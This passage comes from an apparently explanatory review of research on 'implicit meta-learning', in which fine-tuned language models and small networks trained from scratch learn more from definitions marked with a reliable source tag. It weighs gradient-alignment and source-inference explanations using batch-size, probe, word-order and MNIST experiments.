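The gradients of the questions were also longer for the reliable tag, which is odd. The questions contain no tag, and at this point the model has not been trained on bgn or qwe. Nothing distinguishes the two groups of questions yet, so their gradients should have the same average length. The difference could be chance, since the two groups are about different people, but then chance may also have contributed to the difference in inner products. To control for this, researchers could write the definition of bgn once with each tag, without training on either version,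 and compare both gradients with those of the same questions about bgn.

The squared-distance result is the most awkward one for the strong claim. SGD implicitly penalizes the variance of the gradients, which is an average of squared distances, so this measure is the closest to what SGD reduces according to the theory. It showed no advantage for new definitions with the reliable tag. This doesn't refute the strong claim, because the penalty acts on texts in the training data, and for those the distance was smaller with the reliable tag. But the support from new definitions comes only from the other two measures.

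### Why they measured only matching pairs

The penalty concerns all pairs of training texts, while the measurements cover only definitions and their own questions. For m texts with gradients $g_j$ and mean gradient $\bar g$, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert g_j\rVert^2-\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 .$$

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have preferred to compare all pairs but did not have enough memory. A gradient for Pythia-2.8B has 2.8 billion entries and takes about 11 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold only a few.

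The right-hand side of the formula offers a way around this because it needs only a running total of the gradients and the length of each one. Researchers could process the texts one at a time and discard each gradient afterwards. The average inner product over all definitions and questions is just as easy to compute, because it equals the inner product of the two mean gradients. Comparing this with the average for matching pairs would show how much of the alignment is specific to an alias. If the definition of bgn aligned equally well with questions about other people, a training step on it would improve answers in general without teaching the model who bgn is.

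Other research suggests that such controls are necessary. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares gradients across datasets and finds strong alignment when the answers have the same format, even for different tasks, and almost none when the formats differ. Definitions and questions look very different, so a low cosine between their gradients would be unsurprising. Format cannot explain the difference between the tags, because definitions with either tag have the same form. But it could make the difference harder to detect, because a question's gradient covers the standard wording as well as the answer. Computing the gradient from only the answer's tokens would be more precise.

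Alignment can also be high for statements that should pull a model in opposite directions. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compares gradients for factual statements and their negations in the last transformer block and output layer of Qwen3-4B, and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.85. A gradient step that makes an answer more likely in the original sentence would therefore tend to make it more likely in the negated one too. In the tag experiment, researchers could check whether the gradient for the definition of bgn as Darwin aligns better with gradients for correct answers about bgn than with those for wrong answers of the same type.

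The difference between the tags remains, but these points limit what the measurements can establish about its cause. A gradient step on a statement does not automatically help with related questions, and some researchers train models to make it do so. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) assumes that the raw gradient of a document mainly helps a model reproduce the document's wording. Its method adjusts the starting parameters and step sizes until a step on the document also improves answers about it. The first stage of the tag experiment may have a similar effect for one tag, although it was not designed to. The measurements are good evidence of this effect, and therefore of the weak claim. They do not show that small batches caused it, since learning which source to trust could align the gradients in the same way.

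### The effect shrinks with larger batches

To test the strong claim, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size while training on all the data in a single round. The largest batches for Pythia-2.8B held about 16,000 of the roughly 17,000 texts, and at that size the difference between new aliases with the reliable tag and those with the unreliable tag almost disappeared. They also trained Pythia-1B to convergence, with five runs, and the effect again tended to be weaker with larger batches.

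This is the direction that the strong claim predicts. The theory of Smith and colleagues also predicts how quickly the penalty on variance should weaken. For plain SGD with a fixed step size and 17,000 texts, its strength relative to batches of 256 would be:

| Batch size | Relative strength of the penalty |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.1 |
| 256 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 0.001 |

If the effect were proportional to the penalty, it would be nearly gone at a batch size of 4,096, and increasing the batch size to 16,000 would change little. An effect that stayed strong at 4,096 and vanished only near the full batch would be harder to attribute to the penalty. How the effect declines across batch sizes is therefore more informative than its value at the largest one, although these numbers may not hold for Adafactor.

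The small end of the batch-size range is a problem for the strong claim. A batch size of 32 should give a penalty eight times as strong and so a larger effect, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the trend for Pythia-1B may be starting to reverse there. With five runs, this could be noise. It could also be a limit of the theory, because its approximation gets worse with more steps per pass, and a pass with batches of 32 takes over 500 steps.

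A reversal could also have nothing to do with gradient alignment. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same billion tokens many times. It did best on new text with a batch size of 64. At 512 it took fewer steps per pass, so it learned too slowly at first, and it also began to overfit sooner. At 16 it reached a lower training loss than at 64 but eventually did worse on new text. The tag experiment also repeats its data many times, so it would be unsurprising under either account if an intermediate batch size worked best. However, the paper attributes part of the benefit of smaller batches to the regularising effect of noise, so SGD's bias could still contribute.

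### Large batches made everything worse

Larger batches lowered performance on every group of aliases, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the batch-size experiments, since the models may have shown a smaller difference between the tags simply because they had learned less.

Suppose that guessing gives 20% accuracy on new aliases, and that definitions raise this to 40% with the reliable tag and 30% with the unreliable one. If a larger batch halves both gains, the scores become 30% and 25%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, even though the model still learns twice as much from definitions with the reliable tag. A fall in the ratio of the two gains would be better evidence that the model had stopped distinguishing between sources. Even then, the model might have failed to learn how reliable each tag had been, and in that case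 latent-source inference would also predict a smaller difference.

Too few training steps could cause this general decline. Over 20 passes through 17,000 texts, training with batches of 256 takes over 1,300 steps, while full-batch training takes 20. Smith and colleagues show that one pass of SGD moves the parameters about as far as one full-batch step with the step size multiplied by the number of batches. A full-batch step at the original step size therefore moves them only about 1/66 as far as a pass with batches of 256. Training to convergence, as with Pythia-1B, reduces this problem, but models that have converged on the training texts can still differ in how well they answer new questions.

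Other experiments confirm that the effect of taking fewer steps can be mistaken for an effect of batch size. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. When every model saw the same number of examples, larger batches meant fewer steps, and large batches did worse. When every model took 200 steps, performance tended to improve with batch size, because larger batches contained more data. The paper concludes that too few steps explain part of the apparent harm from large batches. Fixing the number of steps also complicates the comparison, because batch size then affects how often the model sees each text.

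The decline of the effect is therefore at best suggestive evidence for the strong claim. An unchanged effect at 16,000 would have counted heavily against the claim, but the decline is also consistent with an account in which the model needs enough training to learn which sources to trust.

### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A fair comparison between batch sizes therefore requires more than equal training loss. The models should also perform equally well on held-back questions about people who kept their real names and about aliases without definitions, since neither group involves a source tag. Researchers would also have to confirm that each model can use definitions at all.

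Reaching this match with large batches may take a different training schedule. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a language model trained with large batches throughout took 75% fewer steps than one trained with small batches but ended with a worse loss. A model that started with small batches and moved to larger ones took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch model and reached a slightly lower loss. A similar schedule in the first stage could produce a model that had learned just as much with a weaker pull towards alignment for much of its training. If the strong claim is right, the difference between the tags should then be smaller, unless the early small-batch steps had already created it.

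Keeping all other settings fixed would not make such a comparison fair. Cattaneo and Shigida found that the effect of Adam's memory for squared gradients depends on the batch size, so the settings that suit batches of 256 may put larger batches at a disadvantage. Researchers would have to tune the optimiser separately for each batch size, or show that the result holds across several settings.

Matched models can still differ in ways that the loss does not capture. *Nexus* (2026) reports better performance on later tasks at the same pretraining loss after training that explicitly rewards similar gradients. The method rewards the cosine between gradients because a version that rewarded their inner product had a much worse pretraining loss than ordinary Adam. *Nexus* attributes this to the optimiser increasing the inner product by making the gradients longer without making them agree. The result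 on later tasks makes it plausible that gradient alignment can affect what a model learns even when the loss is the same. But *Nexus* rewards alignment deliberately, and the strong claim holds only if the much weaker pull towards alignment in ordinary training is enough.

Combining the two kinds of experiment would be more informative. Researchers could repeat Krasheninnikov and colleagues' gradient measurements on matched models whose first stages used different batch sizes, presenting the same new definitions with each tag in turn. If the strong claim is right, the difference in cosine between the tags should shrink as the first-stage batches grow. If the difference stayed the same, something other than small batches would have to explain why the reliable definitions are better aligned.

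## Tests of whether the model tracks source reliability

Gradient measurements don't establish whether a model has learned which source to trust. To test this more directly, some researchers vary how often a source is right and check whether the model's reliance on that source changes accordingly. Others look for a representation of the source in the model's internal activity.

### Tags that are right most of the time

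In the main experiment, one tag was always right in the first stage and the other was always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues relaxed this by adding some aliases that had the reliable tag but definitions that contradicted the answers, and others that had the unreliable tag but definitions that agreed with them. The reliable tag was right for a share α of its aliases, and the unreliable tag was wrong for the same share of its own. The researchers then asked the model "Who is xyz?"

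At α = 0.5 the tags carry no information, and the model treated them alike. It still accepted definitions that agreed with the answers more readily than definitions that contradicted them, so the evidence about an individual alias also matters. As α rose, the model treated the two tags more differently. At α = 0.95 the tag outweighed the evidence about the alias, and the model accepted definitions that contradicted the answers but had the mostly reliable tag more often than definitions that agreed with the answers but had the mostly unreliable tag.

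Latent-source inference predicts the growth with α. With n definitions per tag and the uniform prior from the simple Bayesian model, the tags' expected reliabilities differ by

$$\frac{\alpha n+1}{n+2}-\frac{(1-\alpha)n+1}{n+2}=(2\alpha-1)\,\frac{n}{n+2}.$$

For a thousand definitions this is almost exactly 2α − 1, which gives 0 at α = 0.5, 0.5 at 0.75 and 0.9 at 0.95. But the gradient account predicts much the same pattern. If each confirmed definition strengthens a tag's link to the answers and each contradicted one weakens it equally, the net change in the reliable tag's link is proportional to α − (1 − α), which is also 2α − 1. The sweep therefore shows that the model's response varies gradually with a source's record, but not how the model stores that record.

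The result at 95% is harder to reconcile with ideal inference. Suppose each of the five training answers about the alias doubles the odds that a definition is true if it agrees with the definition, and halves them if it contradicts it. A definition with the mostly reliable tag starts at odds of 19 to 1 and falls to 19 to 32, a probability of 37%, after five contradictions. A definition with the mostly unreliable tag starts at 1 to 19 and rises to 32 to 19, or 63%, after five answers that agree with it. An ideal reader would therefore prefer the definition that the answers confirmed, despite its less reliable tag.

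The tag could outweigh the answers only if each answer changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.8, because 1.8⁵ is roughly 19. That would be weak evidence, since a matching answer about someone's region would multiply the odds by 2.5 even if 40% of people came from that region. Some answers will fit a false definition by chance, since two people may share a gender or an occupation, but this seems unlikely to weaken the answers enough for the tag to outweigh them.

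A likely reason is that the model makes little use of the answers to identify the person behind an alias. In the main experiment, when the answers contradicted an alias's definition, the model never named the person the answers described. If the model gets the name almost entirely from the definition, the tag's general record can easily override what the model has learned about one alias. This behavior fits a habit tied to the tag better than inference from all the evidence.

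### Two news outlets that disagree

Each alias in the tag experiment has only one definition, so the sources never conflict. *Taken out of context* tested which source a model follows when two conflict, using the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For instance, one outlet might say that a chatbot replies in German and the other that it gives the opposite of an adjective.

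For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained descriptions without a named source, each of which agreed with one of the two outlets' reports. The researchers varied the share that agreed with TechNews and chose at random which chatbots TechNews was right about. They then asked the model to recall what the other 20 chatbots do, for which the data contained only the two conflicting reports.

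| Reliability of TechNews | Chatbots it is right about, out of 40 | Expected reliability under a uniform prior | Answers that match TechNews (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.02) |
| 90% | 36 | 0.88 | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 75% | 30 | 0.74 | 0.92 (0.06) |
| 50% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 (0.07) |

The scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs, while the head counts and expected reliabilities were calculated from the stated proportions. The model clearly favoured the better source, even when that source was wrong about a quarter of the chatbots. But the scores do not measure how much it trusted each outlet. The model had to choose between the two descriptions, so a small advantage for TechNews could decide nearly every case. In the third row, a model that chose in proportion to reliability would score 0.75, and one that always followed the better source would score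 1. The result of 0.92 is closer to 1, which is also what a reader who always gave the more probable answer would score.

TechNews was always at least as reliable as the other outlet, and the model followed it 60% of the time even when the two were equally reliable. That could be chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots, or the model may favor the name because it suits a story about chatbots. Swapping the outlets' roles would have settled this, but such a mild preference could not by itself produce scores near 1.

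Another possible explanation, simpler than trust, is that the model learned that unsourced text tends to repeat TechNews, since neither the confirming descriptions nor the test questions name a source. The experiment also tested only recall. When the researchers tried to make the model behave in the way the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive. Still, the experiment extends the finding to a much larger model and to sources with ordinary names. *Out-of-Context Abduction* suggests that inference about the source could also explain this result, but stronger storage of the TechNews descriptions would produce the same answers.

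### Looking for the tag inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the text from these numbers. If h is the list of activations at one layer and token, a common form of probe gives the property a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method with a study by Bürger and colleagues, who trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones. Using the activations of the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, after some further processing, it was right about 94% of new statements.

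Selective retrieval in its original form can work only if the model retrieves the tag from qwe's definition when asked about qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to recover the tag from the model's activations on test questions. The probes failed when definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, even though implicit meta-learning was present. They succeeded when the order was alias, tag and name.

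Next-word prediction offers a simple explanation for the difference. When a definition begins "xyz qwerty", the model has to predict the tag from the alias, so it learns that qwerty follows xyz. A later question about xyz can then activate the same association. When the tag comes first, the model predicts the alias from the tag, and the loss doesn't train it to do the reverse. Success with the alias first therefore doesn't show that the model keeps track of sources when it isn't trained to predict the tag. That result is mainly useful as a check on the method, because it shows that these probes can find the tag when the model has it available.

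The probes did not detect an alias's tag even though the effect was present, so the model doesn't seem to look up the tag at answer time before deciding whether to use the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect probably does not involve suppressing unreliable definitions at test time.

However, the model might encode the tag in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Two features could each be uninformative while their product identifies the tag, or the model could store the tag in a different direction for every alias. The refined retrieval hypothesis also remains possible, because under it the model searches only where reliable definitions are stored and does not need a record of the tag.

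Update-time gating, in which the tag changes what a training step stores and then has no further role, fits the result best. It still has something to explain, because a model that has learned more about bgn than about qwe should show some difference in its activations. The answer may be that the difference is too small to detect. Suppose that the model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly for the reliable tag and b for the unreliable one. A probe that could read only whether the coming answer is correct would guess the tag with an accuracy of

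$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b).$$

With hypothetical scores of 35% and 30%, the accuracy would be 52.5%, barely above chance. The same reasoning weakens the case against answer-time checking. A model that recovered the tag for only a few aliases, and ignored the definition in those cases, could produce a small effect and still leave the probe's accuracy near 50%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a check that works for most aliases than against one that works for only a few.

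### What activations record about learning

*Fresh in memory*, a later paper on training order, shows that a model can retain some information about how it learned an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on six sets of aliases in sequence, then averaged its activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. Retraining on an earlier set moved its average to the recent end. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five moved that set's average further in the same direction, so the position reflects the amount of training as well as its timing.

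To check whether the probes were detecting something simpler, the researchers matched early and late aliases on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size, and separately on seven output statistics related to confidence. At most token positions, matching lowered the probes' accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at random. They also fine-tuned a model to state which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the aliases held out from fine-tuning. Training a model in the same way to name the source tag for some aliases, then testing it on the rest, could reveal a record of the tag that linear probes miss.

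These results make the failed tag probe more informative, because the same group found that a model can record an alias's history without being rewarded for it. But timing and source leave different traces, because later training partly overwrites earlier training, whereas definitions with both tags are shuffled together in the same stage. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the beginning, their probes performed at chance.

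Another training-order experiment is closer to the case of a tag. Every alias appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each, and the probe had to identify which stage a particular question came from. It reached only about 60% accuracy, and the signal disappeared after further training on mixed data. A tag is likewise a detail of one training text, so a model might retain an alias well but not the tag that introduced it. Sample size could matter too. In the two-stage version of the training-order work, the probes had 6,400 aliases per stage to learn from, while the standard second stage of the tag experiment has only 320 new aliases per tag.

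Experiments by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* support the possibility of update-time gating. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410M on statements about invented countries, such as "The capital of X is Y". During training, they left the text unchanged but shifted the model's internal state just before the capital's name towards the state that a different phrasing, such as "Capital of X:", would produce. They made no such change after training.

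The next test used the prompt form "The capital of X:", whose state had not been used to calculate the shift. The model gave the right capital 94.3% of the time after the targeted shift, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10% after a random shift of the state. In other models, some of the benefit is less specific to the targeted shift. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, and the targeted shift raised it to 99.3%.

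The state a model is in when it learns a fact can therefore determine which questions later retrieve that fact, without any intervention when the model answers. A source tag might work the same way. After the first stage, the reliable tag could put the model into a state similar to the one it is in when it answers questions, making a new definition easy to retrieve. This would fit both the effect and the failed probe.

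But the parallel is limited, because Jang and colleagues imposed the shift by hand and studied phrasing rather than trust. They also found that putting an unrelated 30-token passage before a prompt did not change which phrasings could retrieve a fact. They ran that test after learning, but it suggests that text far from the answer has little influence unless the model has learned to use it. The first stage of the tag experiment would therefore have to train the model to use the tag.

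### Why a new tag can beat the reliable one

The unseen tag led to better performance than the reliable tag on entity attribution questions, which contradicts the Bayesian ordering. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this only after two-stage training, which suggests that it has more to do with learning in sequence than with trust.

Interference from earlier names is one possible cause. By the end of the first stage, the model has trained 20 times on each of a thousand definitions with the reliable tag, so it already associates that tag with a thousand names, which could make new names harder to learn. The unseen tag has no such associations when the second stage begins, and in a single round no tag starts with them. If interference is responsible, the wrong names the model gives for reliable aliases should often come from first-stage definitions with the same tag.

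An unseen tag could also speed up learning because the model might predict the rest of the definition less well at first, which would produce larger gradients. The published gradient measurements cover only the reliable and unreliable tags, so measuring gradients for the unseen tag would help test this explanation. This explanation is compatible with both main accounts because it concerns how strongly the model learns a definition, not how it came to distinguish the sources.

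Alternatively, the first stage may teach the model to use reliable definitions for questions about attributes, such as occupation, without improving its ability to state the name. The definitions with the unseen tag might then be stored more like ordinary sentences and be easier to repeat. This would explain why direct questions about names show the anomaly, but not why it disappears in a single round, where the model practises the same attribute questions.

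Researchers could separate the effect of novelty from that of a lack of evidence by adding a fourth tag, whose definitions appear in the first stage without any questions about the same aliases. A Bayesian reader would trust this tag as much as the unseen one, since neither has been proved right or wrong. If the fourth tag scored below the reliable tag while the unseen tag still scored above it, the likely cause would be novelty or interference, and the unseen tag's higher score would no longer count against inference. If both unproven tags scored above the reliable one, that would count strongly against the inference account.

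### Word order and the reversal curse

Implicit meta-learning also depends on how the parts of a definition are arranged. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested all six orders in 20 runs each, with these results for new aliases:

| Order in the definition | Entity attribution questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | Effect | Effect |
| Alias, tag, name | Effect | Effect |
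| Alias, name, tag | No significant effect | Weaker effect |
| Name, alias, tag | No effect | Apparent effect, with unusual learning curves |
| Tag, name, alias | No effect | No effect |
| Name, tag, alias | No effect | No effect |

The last three orders are subject to the reversal curse, the failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". *Taken out of context* gives the example of a model that learns that Johann Xavier Smith was mayor of Icardsville in 2014. When asked for the mayor's name, the model is no more likely than before to produce Smith's. Similarly, a definition that puts the name first teaches the model to predict the alias from the name, but the test questions require it to predict the name from the alias.

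These failures don't favour either account, because a source's reliability can't make a difference if the model cannot use a definition from any source. They can be explained by a lack of alignment between definition and question on the gradient account, or by the model's inability to access what a trusted source said on the inference account. But they do limit how closely the model can be compared to a reader who weighs evidence. A person who trusts a source learns the same thing from "bgn is Darwin" and "Darwin is bgn", whereas the model learns associations that work in only one direction, whatever it infers about the source.

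The order alias, name, tag is more informative because the reversal curse does not affect it. In the first stage, the two kinds of definition still differed significantly on every type of question, so the model could use definitions in this form. New aliases then showed no significant effect on entity attribution questions. Update-time accounts can explain this result because the tag comes after the name. The result is harder to explain with an answer-time account. The model has learned which tag follows each alias and name, so it could recall the name, then the tag, and discount the name accordingly, but it apparently did not do so when asked for a name.

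The effect on ordinary questions was weaker but still highly significant (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸), so the tag must still have had some influence. Perhaps learning to predict the tag changes how the model represents the alias. Probes on models trained with this order could show whether the alias activates a representation of the tag, which would make it plausible that the model does some checking when it answers.

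When the definitions followed the order name, alias, tag, the result was stranger. On ordinary questions, the first-stage definitions showed no significant difference (p = 0.14), yet an apparent effect followed in the second stage, when accuracy fell for new aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases without any definition. The researchers suspect a different mechanism. It would be unwise to count this result as evidence of trust, because if the model never connected the definitions with the answers in the first stage, it is hard to see how it could have learned either tag's record.

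### Tags whose meaning the model already knows

When "is" and "is not" replaced the random tags, the effect appeared only on entity attribution questions. Even this partial effect is hard to reconcile with the strong claim about SGD, because the model had no first stage in which small batches could align the gradients of definitions and questions. For the claim to hold, pre-training must have aligned them, which is possible but very difficult to test. Latent-source inference explains the effect more easily, because the model could already have learned what the words meant.

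The missing effect on attribute questions may be due to their phrasing rather than to the model only half understanding the words. After Jang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M only on plain statements, it completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but never succeeded with the list form "- Capital of X:". Earlier practice with five other phrasings, on different countries, raised accuracy on the list form to 97.7%. Practice on the wrong capitals still raised it to 63.9%, so much of the gain came from learning how to retrieve facts rather than which facts were true.

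Lack of practice could explain the missing effect in the same way. A question such as "What does xyz mean?" is close to the definition, while a question about nationality requires the model to connect the alias with what it knows about the person. The model may have stored the two kinds of definition differently but been unable to use either to answer the harder questions.

In a fairer version, every definition in the first stage would use a neutral word such as "means" and agree with the answers. The second stage would introduce "is" and "is not" for new aliases. If the difference extended to attribute questions, the original failure probably came from lack of practice. If it remained confined to naming, a learned meaning would explain less of implicit meta-learning than the "is" and "isn't" reading suggests.

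## The effect in small networks trained from scratch

Before the tag experiment began, Pythia had been pretrained on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. It had learned who Cleopatra was, and its training text included many examples of people lying, correcting each other and arguing about sources. Fine-tuning may therefore only have attached two new tags to an existing concept of good and bad sources, as the persona hypothesis would suggest. A network trained from scratch starts without any such concept, so if it also learns more from one tag than from another, the difference must arise during the experiment.

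### Numbers in a list

Krasheninnikov and colleagues first tried this with a task about numbers. Each alias stands for a whole number from 0 to 99, and each question asks whether that number is in a list of eight. If xyz stands for 42, the answer to "xyz 2 31 95 42 8 27 6 74?" is "Yes", and the answer to "xyz 2 1 7 9 5 8 0 3?" is "No". A definition consists of a tag, the alias and a number. To connect a definition with the questions, the network needs only the rule that "Yes" means the number is in the list, which it can learn from the questions.

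The network used the Pythia-70M design, with 19 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, but started from random parameters. Of the 8,000 aliases, the first stage used 3,200 with the reliable tag and 3,200 with the unreliable one, each with 12 training questions, half of them answered "Yes". The second stage introduced definitions of 800 new aliases for each tag. Training made 100 passes through the first stage's data and 40 through the second's, using Adafactor and batches of 512.

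A false definition doesn't help a network answer the questions in this task. If the other numbers in the lists are random, a network that used a false definition would get about 7% of the "Yes" questions and 92% of the "No" questions right, or 49.5% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The two tags therefore differ sharply in how useful their definitions are, whereas in the data about people a false definition could still give the right gender or region by chance.

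Implicit meta-learning also appeared in this setting, over 50 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect "weak (yet very statistically significant)" and show it in a graph without stating its size. We can infer little about the size from the significance, because averaging over 50 runs makes even a tiny effect detectable. For example, if the effect had a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, an average effect of half a point would be 3.5 standard errors from zero.

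In the data about people, the effect only became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion parameters. This network is far smaller, so even a weak effect here supports the suspicion that small Pythia models failed the original task partly because they had learned too little about the people in it.

### When the answers are enough

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained the network on more questions about each alias. It then easily reached 99% accuracy on held-back questions, but the reliable definitions no longer made a difference in either stage.

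A likely reason is that the questions already reveal the number. A "Yes" narrows xyz down to eight candidates, and each further "Yes" rules out most of the rest. After three such answers, the expected number of wrong candidates still in play is

$$99 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{99}\right)^3 \approx 0.035 .$$

The original version's 12 questions include six of these answers, so a perfect reasoner would not need the definition. The network reasoned imperfectly, and the definition still helped. With more questions, it could apparently work out nearly every number from the answers, so it had little to gain from learning to use definitions. New aliases in the second stage have only definitions, so the network showed no gain on them.

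This is consistent with both accounts. If the network answers well without the definitions, learning which tag marks reliable definitions helps it little. The gradients from the questions also become small, so the gradients from the definitions have little to align with.

The result does not fit well with a stricter version of latent-source inference, though. More questions would give an ideal reader more evidence that the definitions with the reliable tag are right and the others wrong, so it should trust a new definition with the reliable tag at least as much as before. The network instead stopped using definitions altogether. If it does infer anything about its sources, it seems to do so only when the inference helps it predict the training text.

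### Grids of handwritten digits

The other small-scale experiment uses images instead of text. Bruno Mlodozeniec, a member of the group, built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each alias is a three-by-three grid of digits and stands for a grid of nine labels, one for each digit. There are a billion possible aliases.

In a definition, the network sees the grid with a row of small black and white squares along the top, whose pattern is the source tag, and has to output all nine labels. Questions have no tag, and a thin border marks one digit. The network has to output the label for that digit and "no answer" for the other eight. For each alias, the training questions leave out one of the nine positions, which is used for the test.

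The network was a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, which detects the same small visual patterns anywhere in an image. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it with AdamW for 120,000 steps on batches of 128, with all the data in a single round. Each example used a new random choice of handwriting, so almost no image appeared twice. The test images came from a separate part of MNIST, so their handwriting was new to the network.

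With at least 50 pairs of aliases and label grids, the network did much better on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable pattern than on those with the unreliable one. The gap grew as the number of pairs increased.

The effect therefore does not require training on the same strings ten or twenty times. The facts still recurred constantly, because 120,000 batches of 128 contain over 15 million images. With 1,000 aliases, that would average about 15,000 images per alias. The experiment also helps interpret the puzzling results from T5-3B. Like T5-3B, the network here receives part of each definition as input and produces the rest as output, so that arrangement alone cannot prevent the effect.

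The gap may be larger than in the number task because the information in the definitions is harder to get elsewhere. If the labels are independent of each other, the network can't predict the ninth from the other eight and can learn it only from the definition. In the number task, the answers to some questions help the network answer all the others. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but making the ninth label predictable from the other eight would be an easy way to test it.

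### Why more pairs would help

An ideal reader could work out which pattern to trust from fewer than 50 pairs. In the simple Bayesian model, the tags' expected reliabilities differ by 0.83 after ten definitions for each tag and by 0.96 after 50, so further evidence about the tags cannot explain much growth beyond this point.

The Bayesian reader has an advantage, however, because it is given the facts that sources differ in reliability and that the pattern identifies the source. The network has to learn that a row of squares matters. With only a few aliases, it can learn each one separately without using the pattern. With more aliases and the same number of training steps, it gets less practice on each alias, and a single rule based on the pattern becomes more useful. We would therefore expect the effect to grow with the number of aliases if learning such a rule is the hard part.

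The strong claim about SGD has more trouble explaining why the effect became stronger with more aliases. That claim depends on training steps on a definition and on a question about the same alias coming close together. In a random stream of examples, having ten times as many aliases makes such pairs a tenth as common, so the pull towards aligning definitions with their own questions should weaken accordingly. A defender could reply that the network satisfies this pull separately for each alias when there are few, and only builds a shared adjustment for the pattern when there are many. That is possible, but it again attributes most of the effect to generalisation across aliases.

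The choice of optimiser doesn't support the strong claim either. This network was trained with AdamW in effectively one pass of 120,000 batches. These conditions are far from those that Smith and colleagues assume, and nobody has shown that AdamW favours gradient alignment in a setting like this, where the effect is strong.

### Marking text about people who recur

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which a marker indicates something other than whether a text is true. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each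 fact in varied wording, and about one bit after 100 exposures.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the training text. Only an eighth of the text was useful, meaning it was about people whose biographies would appear 100 times. The rest consisted of biographies in the same style, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With 200,000 people in the useful text, each junk person has about 1.4 biographies on average. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven between junk and useful text.) In some versions, they put the same special token at the start of every useful biography.

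| Other seven-eighths of the text | Special token on useful text | Exposures to useful facts | Knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | No | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| Junk | No | 300 | 1/3 |
| Junk | No | 600 | 2/3 |
| Junk | No | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Junk | Yes | 100 | 1/2 |
| Junk | Yes | 300 | Same |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | No | 100 | Same |

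Without the token, junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by up to 95%, and ten times as many exposures did not fully make up for it. The token reduced the loss to half. The last row suggests that junk does damage by constantly introducing new facts, since the same amount of repetitive text did no harm.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn on its own which kinds of text are rich in knowledge and prioritize them, so they recommend adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to training text. In their experiment, biographies count as "useful" only because the same people come up again. The junk biographies are no less accurate, and nothing contradicts them, so the token does not indicate credibility, even though the comparison with Wikipedia might suggest it does.

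The experiment also differs from implicit meta-learning in what the training rewards. A model that remembers a recurring person predicts that person's next 99 biographies better, so the loss directly favours learning the marked text. In the second stage of the tag experiment, nothing favours learning more from the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the closer parallel is with their first stage, where accuracy on reliable aliases rises as the tag becomes a better guide to which definitions are right.

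A closer test would train the model further on text about new people, half of them with the token and half without, all with the same number of exposures. If the model stored more about those with the token, it would have carried over a tendency to learn more from marked text. The test questions should leave the token out, because a token in the prompt could improve the model's recall even if it had not stored more.

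The published result could arise because the token lets the model process marked and unmarked biographies differently, so that a training step on junk disturbs less of what the model has stored about the recurring people. This would be a kind of update-time effect, and it would not require the model to represent anything about the quality of the text beyond that difference in processing. The capacity measurements cannot confirm this mechanism because they only record how much the model knows at the end of training.

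### What a small network can infer

The experiments with numbers and digits show that implicit meta-learning can occur without human language or a prior concept of trust. This favours a general learning mechanism over any explanation that depends on what language models learn from human text. The persona hypothesis may still explain part of the effect in large models, but it cannot explain all of it.

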